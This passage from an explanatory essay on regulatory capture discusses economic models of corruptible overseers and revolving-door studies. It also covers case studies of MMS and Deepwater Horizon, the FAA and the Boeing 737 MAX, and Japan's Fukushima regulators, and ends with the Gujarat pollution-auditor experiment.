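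Carpenter and Moss give an example from workplace safety. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms that had met the federal limits on cotton dust no longer asked for the limits to change. He presumed that they valued the rules because newcomers would have to pay to meet them. But the rules could also have survived through inertia, because American law is hard to change, or because the public supported them. Stigler's study of trucks is less open to Noll's objection, because he predicted a pattern across the states that might not have appeared.

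### The price of an overseer's silence

Stigler ended his article by telling critics of the ICC that preaching to the commissioners was useless. Critics had to change the Commission's political support and stop commissioners from being rewarded for serving the carriers. Tirole's model of the designer, the overseer and the restrained party (economists call them the principal, the supervisor and the agent) shows how large an alternative reward would have to be. Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulated industries in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991).

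In the model, the designer cannot see some fact about the restrained party, such as whether a building is safe. The overseer sometimes finds proof. He can hide this proof, but he cannot forge it. Hiding it is worth an amount R to the restrained party, which will therefore pay anything up to R for his silence. A dollar of side payment is worth only k to the overseer, where k lies between 0 and 1, because he may have to take the money in an inconvenient form and may get caught. The best offer he can receive is thus worth kR to him. If w is what the designer pays him for reporting the proof, he will report honestly only if

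w ≥ kR

Take an inspector who finds that a warehouse has no working sprinklers. New ones would cost the owner $200,000, so R is $200,000. The owner cannot safely hand over cash but could give the inspector's brother a well-paid job, and the inspector values each dollar spent that way at 30 cents. The owner's best offer is then worth $60,000 to him, and the designer must make an honest report worth at least that much. The designer has three ways to keep the inspector honest:

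| What the designer does | R | k | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the reward to match the best offer | $200,000 | 0.3 | $60,000 |
| Lowers R by accepting sprinklers at half the price | $100,000 | 0.3 | $30,000 |
| Lowers k by checking inspectors' family ties and finances | $200,000 | 0.1 | $20,000 |
| Lowers both R and k | $100,000 | 0.1 | $10,000 |

Heavier penalties can make the problem worse. If the owner also faces a fine of $300,000 when the inspector reports him, R rises to $500,000, and with k at 0.3 the inspector needs a reward of $150,000 to report honestly. A designer who raises fines without paying inspectors more or watching them more closely may get fewer honest reports.

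Laffont and Tirole concentrated on lowering R. A regulated monopoly that can keep whatever it saves on costs has a lot to gain from hiding how low its costs could be. If the government reimburses its costs instead, it gains less from hiding them but also has less reason to save. Laffont and Tirole concluded that the danger of capture is a reason to accept weaker incentives to save and some waste. The cheaper sprinklers involve a similar sacrifice if they protect the building less well.

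The basic model leaves out one drawback of rewards, which is that an inspector who can forge evidence may invent defects to collect the reward, or threaten to do so unless the owner pays him. Inspectors also differ in how much they value a side payment, so a reward large enough to keep the most corruptible honest is more than the rest need. Researchers have nonetheless tried changing inspectors' incentives, most notably in an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Models of armed guards apply similar reasoning to a force that could seize the whole state.

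Stigler had already speculated about what makes k high. He suggested that so many politicians are lawyers because any business can hire a congressman's law firm, but would have to bribe a congressman who was a doctor. If he was right, a designer who bans only cash gifts will not reduce k much, because the restrained party will pay in some legal form.

### Threats

A company can also punish an overseer. *Capture by Threat* (2003), by Ernesto Dal Bó and Rafael Di Tella, is a mathematical model of policymakers whom interest groups can harm. A policymaker in the model wants to be re-elected and would choose good policies if left alone. Once a group can credibly threaten to harm him, he gives way whenever resisting would hurt him more than adopting a bad policy. A policymaker who would refuse a bribe can therefore still be captured.

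Threats are also cheap, because a company has to carry out a threat only if it fails, whereas it has to pay a bribe that works. In the warehouse example, suppose the owner can respond to a bad report with lawsuits and complaints that would cost the inspector $50,000. The reward must then rise to $110,000 to cover both this loss and the $60,000 offer. The designer might do better to pay the inspector's legal costs and protect him from dismissal.

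Successful threats leave little evidence, because the official gives in and nothing further happens. It is therefore hard to measure how common they are, and Dal Bó and Di Tella's contribution is mainly theoretical. The fear Ford described in 1971 is an example of the political form. A documented threat is better evidence of capture than most, because it shows the company's intent directly.

### The revolving door

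The movement of staff between regulators and the companies they regulate is easier to study, because careers are documented. A regulator who hopes for a job in the industry might go easy on future employers, or he might be tough to show them how good he is. Posner made the second argument in 1974, writing that employees would resent a lazy agency because its reputation would spoil their chances of private employment.

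*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (Tabakovic and Wollmann, 2018) found evidence of leniency at the US Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors usually hire a law firm to handle their applications, and these firms like to recruit the Office's examiners. At 2024 rates, an examiner with two years' experience typically earned between $75,000 and $104,000, while one with a law degree could start at a private firm on as much as $160,000. Junior examiners have wide discretion because their supervisors are too busy to check much. Every letter the Office sends about an application names both the examiner and the law firm.

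Tabakovic and Wollmann linked about one million patent applications, decided between 2001 and 2016, to the later careers of the examiners who handled them. The US Patent and Trademark Office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not pick easy cases from firms they liked. Examiners who later left for a law firm had granted it between 12.6 and 17.6 per cent more patents than they granted other firms. The gap remained when they compared decisions by the same examiner and accounted for some firms generally filing stronger applications.

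An examiner might still have favoured a firm because he genuinely thought well of its work, and joined it for the same reason. Several further results count against this:

- Examiners were also more generous to firms in the same postal district as their eventual employer, though these firms had not hired them.
- The extra leniency towards future employers averaged 16 percentage points in years of strong job growth and 7.4 points in weak years.
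- Examiners who later joined law firms granted more patents to firms near their old colleges, where they were more likely to end up working. Examiners who stayed at the Office showed no such pattern.
- Patents granted to future employers received 21 to 27 per cent fewer citations from later patents, which suggests that the inventions were less important.

This is strong evidence that examiners favoured firms they might work for. The law firms' role is less certain. Some firms advertise how many former examiners they employ, but Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that their results do not imply explicit deals. An examiner may only want to avoid a quarrel with a firm where he will soon apply for a job. The study therefore meets the first two of Carpenter and Moss's requirements fairly well, if good patents are the measure of the public interest, but it does not show intent by the industry.

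Lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets, seem to have behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31 per cent of them later joined private law firms. The paper measured how tough the lawyers had been by the damages the SEC collected, whether prosecutors also brought criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive.

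SEC lawyers who left for firms that often defend clients against the agency had been tougher than their colleagues. An increase in the new employer's specialisation in this defence work from the middle of the range to the top quarter was associated with 28 per cent higher damages, a 6.8 per cent higher likelihood of criminal proceedings and a 7.4 per cent higher likelihood of charges against the chief executive. Lawyers who left for other kinds of firm had not been tougher in the same way, and the result held when the researchers allowed for education, experience and the likelihood of leaving. This is evidence against the explanation that good lawyers simply win bigger cases and get better jobs. Some outcomes were weaker for lawyers based in Washington and for those whose new firms employed many former SEC staff. The published version, *The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes*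 (2015), kept the main finding and these exceptions.

The study covers only cases the SEC brought. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer could have dropped an investigation early, and the SEC does not publish data on people it investigated but never charged. Michael Smallberg of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, raised this point in The New York Times' *Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*. His group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues found no sign of leniency in cases that had attracted heavy media coverage, where lawyers would have found it harder not to file charges. This is reassuring, but it is only indirect evidence about investigations that were dropped.

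The two studies are compatible because they measured different things. Tabakovic and Wollmann compared how an examiner treated a future employer with how he treated everyone else. deHaan and colleagues mostly compared one lawyer's overall record with another's. Someone looking for a job could do impressive work in general but be lenient with one firm. The patent data suggest this, since patents granted by examiners who later left for law firms received 6 to 9 per cent more citations than their colleagues' patents, except when the patents went to future or possible employers.

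A ban on taking industry jobs might therefore deprive an agency of some of its best people, as both sets of researchers warn. A narrower rule that keeps officials away from cases involving likely employers fits the evidence better, though it would be hard to apply at an agency where half the industry is a likely employer. The balance of benefit and harm probably also differs between agencies, as CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues.

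### Shared identity, status and relationships

Some overseers side with an industry without expecting to gain anything. The law professor James Kwak calls this cultural capture, in a chapter on the financial crisis in Carpenter and Moss's 2014 volume. Financial regulators often have to answer questions that the evidence does not settle, such as whether a new product makes banks safer, so they rely partly on the judgement of people they trust. Kwak argues that they more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, admire as successful or clever, or know personally. Regulators who share bankers' education and friends may come to share their opinions too, and will sincerely believe that they reached those opinions on the merits.

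Kwak supports this with research on social influence and with the behaviour of American financial regulators before the crisis of 2007 to 2009. The general psychology is plausible, but many academic economists also believed that financial markets could largely look after themselves, so the regulators could have picked up the idea from economics rather than from the industry. Separating the two explanations would require comparing regulators who started with similar views but had different ties to the industry.

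Senior officials may be the most exposed to capture. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, considered the research on the SEC's enforcement staff inconclusive and turned to the heads of its divisions, whose moves to and from the industry may expose the agency to cultural bias. If so, studies of trial lawyers could miss this bias.

Cultural capture fits the Carpenter-Moss definition awkwardly, because the definition requires the industry to have acted to redirect policy. Banks that seek out regulators and entertain them to win them over meet that requirement, but friendships that form because regulators and bankers went to the same universities do not, even though the public may suffer equally in both cases.

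### Dependence on the industry's knowledge

An overseer can also favour the party he oversees because he knows too little to do otherwise. In *Complexity, Capacity, and Capture*, another chapter of the same volume, the political scientist Nolan McCarty analysed regulators' dependence on industry for information. Complex industries change quickly, and most of the people who understand them work in them. A regulator who lacks their expertise may do more harm by guessing than by accepting a proposal he knows is biased.

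Suppose a regulator wants to set a limit that produces a risk level of 0, and the firm he regulates would like a level of 10. Only the firm knows exactly which limit will produce which risk. If the regulator sets the limit himself, he will miss his target by 12 in one direction or the other. If he minds every unit of error equally, he will accept the firm's proposal, which misses his target by only 10. Nobody has bribed, threatened or befriended him, and he has made the best choice for the public that his knowledge allows. If he hires engineers who reduce his error to 6, he will do better to set the limit himself.

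More money for the agency's own experts is therefore a remedy here, but higher rewards for honesty would achieve nothing because the regulator is already honest. McCarty's argument is mainly a model and does not show how often regulators are in this position. Dependence alone is also not capture in Carpenter and Moss's sense. A firm has not captured its regulator merely by knowing more, though it may have if it withholds test results or lobbies to stop the agency from hiring engineers.

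Cutting regulators off from the industry would also deprive them of its information. Tai (2016), in *Regulatory capture and quality*, modelled lobbying that changes a regulator's preferences. Some of this lobbying also produces information that improves the rules, and companies have more reason to provide that information if it can win the regulator over. Tai concluded that making a regulator immune to influence is not generally best. In his model, the designer prefers a regulator who can be swayed by useful information but starts out more opposed to the industry than the designer is.

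## What happens when a safety regulator depends on the companies it inspects?

A safety regulator usually knows less about a drilling rig, an aircraft or a reactor than the engineers who work on it, so it has to rely on their employers for much of its information. Official inquiries examined this dependence after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Critics called the regulator captured in all three cases. Some of these claims are much stronger than others by Carpenter and Moss's three-part test.

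### The Minerals Management Service and Deepwater Horizon

James Watt, the US Interior Secretary, created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982, largely because the government was losing money on oil and gas royalties. Christopher Carrigan explains in *Reform in Real Time* that the US Geological Survey, an agency of scientists, had until then collected the royalties companies owed on oil and gas from federal land. An independent panel accused it of costing the government hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Watt moved royalty collection to MMS and also put the new agency in charge of offshore drilling. MMS therefore leased the seabed to oil companies, collected their payments and enforced safety and environmental rules on their rigs.

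The industry grew much faster than its regulator. Deepwater wells in production in the Gulf of Mexico rose from 65 in 1985 to more than 600 in 2009, while the number of federal inspectors rose from 55 to 58 in about twenty years. In his doctoral dissertation, *Structured to Fail?*, Carrigan (2012) calculated that the budget of MMS's offshore division fell by 38 per cent after inflation in the 15 years to 1997. By 2009 it had only returned to its 1986 level.

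MMS also needed to hire people from the industry. Its former director, Elizabeth Birnbaum, compared training an inspector to training an auto mechanic, saying that nobody could understand a rig without spending time "under the hood". Many inspectors had learned the job while working for oil companies on the platforms they later inspected.

As companies moved into deeper water, MMS developed its standards with them. In 1991 it began discussing whether operators should have a formal system for managing safety. The American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, published recommended practices, which companies were free to ignore. According to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed after the disaster, MMS tried under several administrations to require such systems. The industry opposed the requirement,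 and MMS did not adopt it until the autumn of 2010.

MMS also proposed requiring companies to report more about accidents, but it dropped the proposal after the White House budget office accepted the industry's complaints about cost. Companies therefore had no legal duty to report near misses or uncontrolled releases of oil and gas. The United States had the highest reported rate of offshore deaths among comparable countries but the lowest reported rate of injuries, which the National Commission took as a sign that many injuries went unreported.

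On 20 April 2010 BP's Macondo well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon, a rig drilling off Louisiana. The explosion killed 11 workers, and about 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped before engineers capped the well in July. The commission blamed mistakes by BP and two contractors, Halliburton and Transocean. It listed nine decisions that increased the risk, at least seven of which saved time. MMS had approved one of the nine, BP's plan to set a cement plug in seawater 3,000 feet below the sea floor.

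The Interior Department's inspector general supplied the most notorious evidence against MMS. Reports in 2008 found that nine employees of a programme that collected royalties in oil and gas instead of cash, then sold the fuel, had taken meals, trips and other gifts from companies. Two admitted brief sexual relationships with industry contacts. Another report, released a month after the explosion, covered the office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, one of five that oversaw drilling in the Gulf. Between 2000 and 2007 its staff had accepted lunches, tickets to sporting events, and hunting and fishing trips. In Time's *The Minerals Management Service*, the office's manager explains that his inspectors had known the oil workers since childhood and that they hunted and fished together.

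### Did revenue, politics or the industry weaken MMS?

In *Captured by Disaster?* (2014), Carrigan doubted that MMS was a case of capture, though he conceded that it looked at first glance like "perhaps the clearest case of capture in recent history". Carpenter and Moss put his chapter in the part of their book about misdiagnosed capture.

Many people blamed MMS's conflicting duties. The agency could collect royalties only if companies produced oil, but strict safety enforcement would slow production. In ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*, National Commission co-chair Bob Graham said the government's desire for oil money had "consistently led to revenue trumping safety". Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had given a similar reason for breaking up the agency.

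Carrigan agrees that conflicting duties can harm a regulator. He compared performance scores for 144 federal agencies and found that those combining regulation with other work generally did worse. But he thinks the duty to collect revenue had little to do with lax safety regulation at MMS. The revenue staff worked in Colorado and the safety staff mostly near the Gulf, and the two groups cooperated badly. The offshore division often failed to give the royalty auditors the production figures they needed, so if anything, regulation was hindering revenue collection.

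Critics also pointed out that Congress let MMS keep some of the rent on offshore leases. This gave inspectors little reason to be lenient, because the rent came only from leases that were not yet producing oil and Congress fixed the amount in advance. With the important exception of the Lake Charles office, the gifts are also weaker evidence than they first appear. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), Carrigan stressed that most of the worst behaviour took place in the revenue unit, far from the people who inspected rigs.

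Carrigan sees a more serious conflict inside the offshore division, where the same managers both leased the seabed and regulated drilling. In his view, elected politicians settled that conflict in favour of drilling:

- **Laws.** In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deepwater leases. In 2006 it ordered MMS to offer more than eight million acres of the Gulf within a year, much of which had been closed to drilling.
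- **Hearings.** MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt substantially with regulation between 1982 and 1995. They testified at only one in the next 14 years, and it was mainly about drilling on land.
- **Public opinion.** In 1990 Americans told Gallup by almost four to one that protecting the environment should come before economic growth. By early 2010 those who put growth first were ahead by 15 percentage points.

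The industry's record also made cooperation look reasonable. Offshore operations had spilled about 121,000 barrels in the 35 years before 2010, far less than in the decade before that. Less than three weeks before the explosion, Obama said modern rigs "generally don't cause spills". Carrigan himself warns that a good record can conceal a small risk of catastrophe.

Carrigan's argument works well against the revenue theory but less well against capture. Voters who wanted more drilling had not asked for companies to be allowed to leave near misses unreported. According to the National Commission, the industry fought specific proposals on near-miss reporting and safety management, and MMS failed to adopt them. The Commission also found that companies had successfully sought help from Congress and other politicians to speed up permits, so some of the political pressure Carrigan describes came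 from the industry.

The industry therefore probably weakened particular safety rules, which would be the corrosive kind of capture. Capture of the whole agency is unproven. A 1978 law required the Interior Department both to develop offshore oil quickly and to protect people and the environment, so officials who favoured development could say they were following the law. It also hasn't been shown that the missing rules would have prevented the blowout.

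### What changed after the spill

A month after the explosion, Salazar ordered MMS split into three bodies for leasing, safety and revenue. The department completed the split in October 2011. It also made safety management systems compulsory, and a 2013 rule gave any worker on a rig the authority to stop dangerous work and required companies to have independent audits.

The National Commission had recommended going further, by creating a safety agency with its own statutory powers, a director appointed for a fixed term of five or six years, and a budget funded by industry fees. Graham and his co-chairman, William Reilly, complained that under Salazar's plan the new divisions would still answer to the same senior official.

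Carrigan concluded that the split had changed little about how the staff worked together. Political attention had also faded. The New York Times and The Washington Post published more than 200 articles mentioning offshore oil or gas in May 2010, but by August coverage was approaching its usual level. In June 2012 the government offered nearly 39 million acres of the central Gulf for lease.

### Boeing, the FAA and the 737 MAX

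The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decides whether new aircraft designs meet US safety standards. It has never had enough engineers to check every part itself, and for decades the law has allowed it to delegate some of the work. In 2019 its acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing everything in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and an extra $1.8 billion.

To have a design certified, a manufacturer first submits plans that list the rules the design must meet and the tests or calculations that will show it does. The FAA chooses which items to review itself. For the rest, authorised employees of the manufacturer check their colleagues' work and sign approvals on the FAA's behalf. The FAA supervises these employees and issues the final certificate.

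The FAA used to appoint individual Boeing engineers to this role, and they reported directly to the agency. In 2009 the FAA gave Boeing an Organization Designation Authorization, which let the company select and manage these employees itself. By the time of the crashes, about 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated unit, and an FAA office of roughly 45 oversaw them.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, though the aircraft had two. Boeing had promised airlines that pilots of older 737s would not need simulator training for the MAX, and had agreed to give Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if its pilots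 needed it.

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure investigated for 18 months and published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* in September 2020. The report describes how Boeing played down its MCAS software from early on. Minutes of a 2013 Boeing meeting recorded a worry that presenting MCAS as a new function might lead to more certification work and training. The company decided to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing system.

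In March 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to let the company leave the MCAS software out of the pilots' manual, saying it operated only far outside normal flight. By then Boeing had begun to give the software more power and extend it to lower speeds. Forkner noticed the change in a simulator that November and told a colleague that he had unknowingly lied to regulators, but he did not correct his statement to them. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the new version, but the officials deciding on pilot training did not, and they approved training that never mentioned MCAS.

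On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board. In December FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the 737 MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people.

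The House committee blamed both Boeing's concealment and the FAA's "grossly insufficient oversight". It found that Boeing employees with delegated authority knew of problems but did not tell the FAA. In 2012, for example, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the employees with delegated authority said they perceived potential undue pressure, and 29 per cent were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The committee also described FAA managers twice overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, over the MAX's rudder cables and over lightning protection on the 787 airliner.

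The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and other reviewers judged the system less harshly. In January 2020, a special committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary concluded that delegation was basically sound and that the FAA had followed its procedures. Those findings do not answer the complaint about MCAS, because officials can follow every procedure and still approve something they have not been told about.

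Boeing's intent is unusually well documented. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors worth more than $2.5 billion, the company admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. (A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, of fraud in 2022, after his lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had withheld information from him.) But this deception does not show that the FAA was captured, because an official whom a company deceives has not taken its side. The two disputes in which FAA specialists were overruled are better evidence of capture, although two is not many for an agency that makes thousands of technical decisions.

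The New York Times reported in 2019 that Boeing had also helped shape a law that made it harder for the FAA to take back delegated work. The law was signed weeks before the Lion Air crash, too late to affect the approval of the MAX, but Boeing's role in it shows that the company was working to reduce direct government checks.

### Delegation after the crashes

Congress kept delegation but tightened the rules for it in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA must now approve the people a manufacturer picks for its delegated unit, and it assigns its own advisers to them. Manufacturers must disclose more about safety-critical systems, and their managers may not interfere with employees acting for the FAA. The agency must also review new critical features itself, including assumptions about how pilots will react, before it can delegate them.

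The Act required an expert review, which reported in February 2024, seven weeks after a panel blew off the side of a 737 MAX in flight. The review found that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced, but not eliminated, the opportunities for retaliation against the unit's members.

The FAA had meanwhile taken back one of Boeing's routine powers, issuing the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs. The agency began issuing all of these certificates itself for the 737 MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume the work for some aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA alternating weeks. Earlier that year it had renewed Boeing's wider authorisation for three years, until the middle of 2028. Boeing therefore entered 2026 with most of its delegated powers intact, but under closer supervision than before the crashes.

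### Japan's nuclear regulator and TEPCO

Before 2011, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's nuclear plants. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which also promoted nuclear power. A separate Nuclear Safety Commission wrote guidelines and advised the government. Officials moved between posts in the ministry every few years, so few of them knew as much as the engineers at the power companies. The largest of these companies, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), ran the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

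Some warning signs were public years before the accident. In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the government that the company had concealed cracks. Officials gave TEPCO information that identified him, and took two years to make the affair public. TEPCO had been falsifying safety records for years.

After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament set up an independent commission under Kiyoshi Kurokawa. The commission interviewed 1,167 people, and its July 2012 report described regulators who asked the companies what they wanted before making a rule. In the early 1990s, for example, the Nuclear Safety Commission told operators that they did not need to prepare for a long loss of all electrical power, which can stop a reactor's cooling. It then asked the operators to write the justification.

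NISA was similarly passive about flooding. By 2006, both NISA and TEPCO knew that a tsunami reaching the level of the Fukushima site could cut off all power there. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing about this, but it gave no specific instructions. That year the government issued stricter earthquake guidelines, and NISA asked operators to check their existing plants against them. TEPCO quietly put off its final report until 2016, and NISA did not object.

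TEPCO also kept important information from NISA. In 2008 its engineers calculated that a tsunami at the site could reach 15.7 metres, when the reactor buildings stood only about 10 metres above the sea. Executives sent the question to a civil engineering society for further study instead of building defences. TEPCO did not give NISA the figure until 7 March 2011.

Four days later a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami of roughly that height over the plant. The water flooded the backup generators and electrical equipment, the cooling failed, and the fuel in three reactors melted. About 150,000 people had to leave their homes.

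The parliamentary commission called the accident man-made and blamed collusion among the government, the regulators and TEPCO. It described their relationship as "a typical example of 'regulatory capture'". According to the commission, the operators had reason to resist new rules, which could have forced them to shut reactors for repairs and helped opponents who were suing to close plants. The operators fought such rules through their trade association, the Federation of Electric Power Companies, and drew out the negotiations.

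Not everyone accepted this explanation. Kurokawa himself wrote in the English edition that the fundamental causes lay in Japanese culture, including a reluctance to question authority. Critics objected that this excused the individuals responsible. A separate government inquiry put more weight on a shared belief that a severe accident could not happen in Japan. Regulators who held that belief might have been lenient without any lobbying, though they could also have picked it up from the industry, as theories of cultural capture would predict.

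Japan replaced both regulators in September 2012 with a Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the economy ministry. The new law let the authority apply new standards to old reactors, which the operators had long resisted. It also restricted staff from returning to ministries that promote nuclear power. In November 2024 the authority formally rejected a reactor restart for the first time, at Tsuruga, because it could not rule out an active fault under the reactor.

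Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority still faces pressures that its predecessor, NISA, faced. In 2023 the government moved the limit on how long reactors can operate from the authority's law to one that the economy ministry administers. The authority's commissioners voted four to one to accept the change. In January 2026 Chubu Electric Power acknowledged that it might have understated the earthquake risk at its Hamaoka plant by selecting data improperly. The authority had learned of the problem from an informant and stopped its review of the plant. The authority was more independent than NISA, but it still depended on companies for the data it reviewed.

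### Which dependence mattered most?

Money from the companies explains little in these cases. The rent that MMS kept gave its inspectors no reason to be lenient, and neither the FAA nor NISA depended on payments from the companies it inspected. A shortage of public money mattered more, because it left MMS with too few inspectors and the FAA with too few engineers.

A duty to promote the industry did more harm. It gave officials at both MMS and NISA a respectable reason to put off expensive rules. But removing that duty is not enough. Congress ended the FAA's formal duty to promote aviation in 1996, two decades before the agency approved pilot training that left out MCAS.

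All three regulators depended on the companies for information, and this did the most damage when a company used it to hide a danger. MMS had no right to routine reports of near misses, the FAA's training officials did not know what MCAS could do, and NISA received TEPCO's tsunami estimate four days before the wave. The FAA was the most dependent, because Boeing's own employees did much of the checking.

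The cases also differ in how well they meet the three-part test:

| Regulator | Measure of the public interest | Shift away from it | The industry's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMS | Unclear, since the law wanted both rapid drilling and safety | Safety rules delayed or dropped | Lobbying, alongside wide political support for drilling |
| FAA | Clear, since the law put safety first | Inadequate training approved and some specialists overruled | Deception that Boeing admitted, but mostly about one system |
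| Japan's nuclear regulators | Fairly clear, since their job was to prevent accidents | Weak rules and long delays over many years | Sustained lobbying, and a tsunami estimate withheld |

Japan's case best meets the test. Its regulators repeatedly gave way to the operators on several subjects over two decades, and the commission showed what the operators wanted and how they pursued it. The FAA case has the strongest evidence of a company's intent, but less evidence that the agency took the company's side.

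Even in Japan, it is harder to show that capture caused the disaster. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled three to one that the state did not owe damages to evacuees. The majority reasoned that if the government had ordered a sea wall, TEPCO would have designed it for the tsunami the company had predicted, but the real one was larger and came from a different direction. The dissenting judge thought a competent regulator would also have made TEPCO waterproof the buildings that housed the emergency power equipment.

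## What happens when the inspected party pays the inspector?

Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX. In many other industries a separate firm does the checking, but the company being checked chooses and pays that firm. Companies hire the accountants who audit their books, borrowers pay the agencies that rate their bonds, and factories pay private firms to measure their pollution. Governments often rely on the results.

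The company wants a clean report, because a bad one can bring fines, expensive repairs or a lower share price. The inspector wants to keep the company's business, and a strict inspector may lose customers to a lenient one. Leniency also saves work, since an inspector who already knows what the report will conclude has little reason to collect evidence. Neither side has to risk a bribe, because the company can reward the inspector through an ordinary fee. In Tirole's supervisor model, this makes the inspector's silence cheap to buy.

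Evidence that inspectors act on these incentives comes from Gujarat, India, where researchers changed how auditors were chosen and paid at some factories but not at others.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulates about 20,000 industrial plants. In 1996 the state's High Court decided that the Board's inspections were not working and ordered highly polluting plants to submit an independent audit every year. Each plant hired a private audit firm, whose staff visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent a report to the plant and the Board.

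The rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the Board could strike off auditors who filed false reports. A plant with bad readings risked a fine or closure.

Hardly anyone trusted the reports. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit. The visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so auditors were probably skipping some measurements and inventing the results. The Board considered the reports too inaccurate to use and barely reviewed them. Industry then asked the High Court to abolish the audits, arguing that the Board was not following them up, but the court refused.

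### The experiment

Duflo and her colleagues worked with the Board to test a different system on all 473 eligible plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. They picked about half the plants at random and made four changes there in 2009 and 2010:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
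3. Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random fifth of the readings.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Late in the second year the engineers also re-checked a sample of plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors. Auditors in that system had reported that 93 per cent of plants were within the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust) from boiler chimneys, but 59 per cent of the re-checks found levels above it. Most of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

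| | Ordinary system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings that auditors put between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Re-checks that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 in the second year. The same firms reported more violations at plants that could not choose or pay them. The false reports therefore came largely from letting plants choose and pay their auditors, and replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones would not have been enough.

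About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than those in the comparison group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this gap, and capping the highest readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Water pollution fell most, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the project, describes the result more loosely as a 28 per cent cut in "air and water pollutants".

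The improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. The Board's penalties probably explain this, since honest reports changed what plants did only where a bad report was likely to bring a costly penalty. When the Board's own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time. Plants less than 50 per cent over the limit faced such action in under 10 per cent of cases.

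The ordinary system in Gujarat comes close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's three-part test for capture. The legal limits provide a measure of the public interest, and the re-checks show that the reports departed from it. The experiment shows what would probably have happened without the plants' influence, something that usually can't be observed. Evidence of the plants' intent is less direct, but *What Does Reputation Buy?* (2013), by the same four economists, reports that both the plants and the Board said plants shopped for auditors who would pass them.

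### How far the result carries

The researchers introduced the first three changes together, so they could not tell how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, though this comparison was not randomised. The researchers also expected the effect of each change to depend on the others. An auditor could pocket higher pay, or share it with the plant, if nobody checked his work. And if plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still bring in business.

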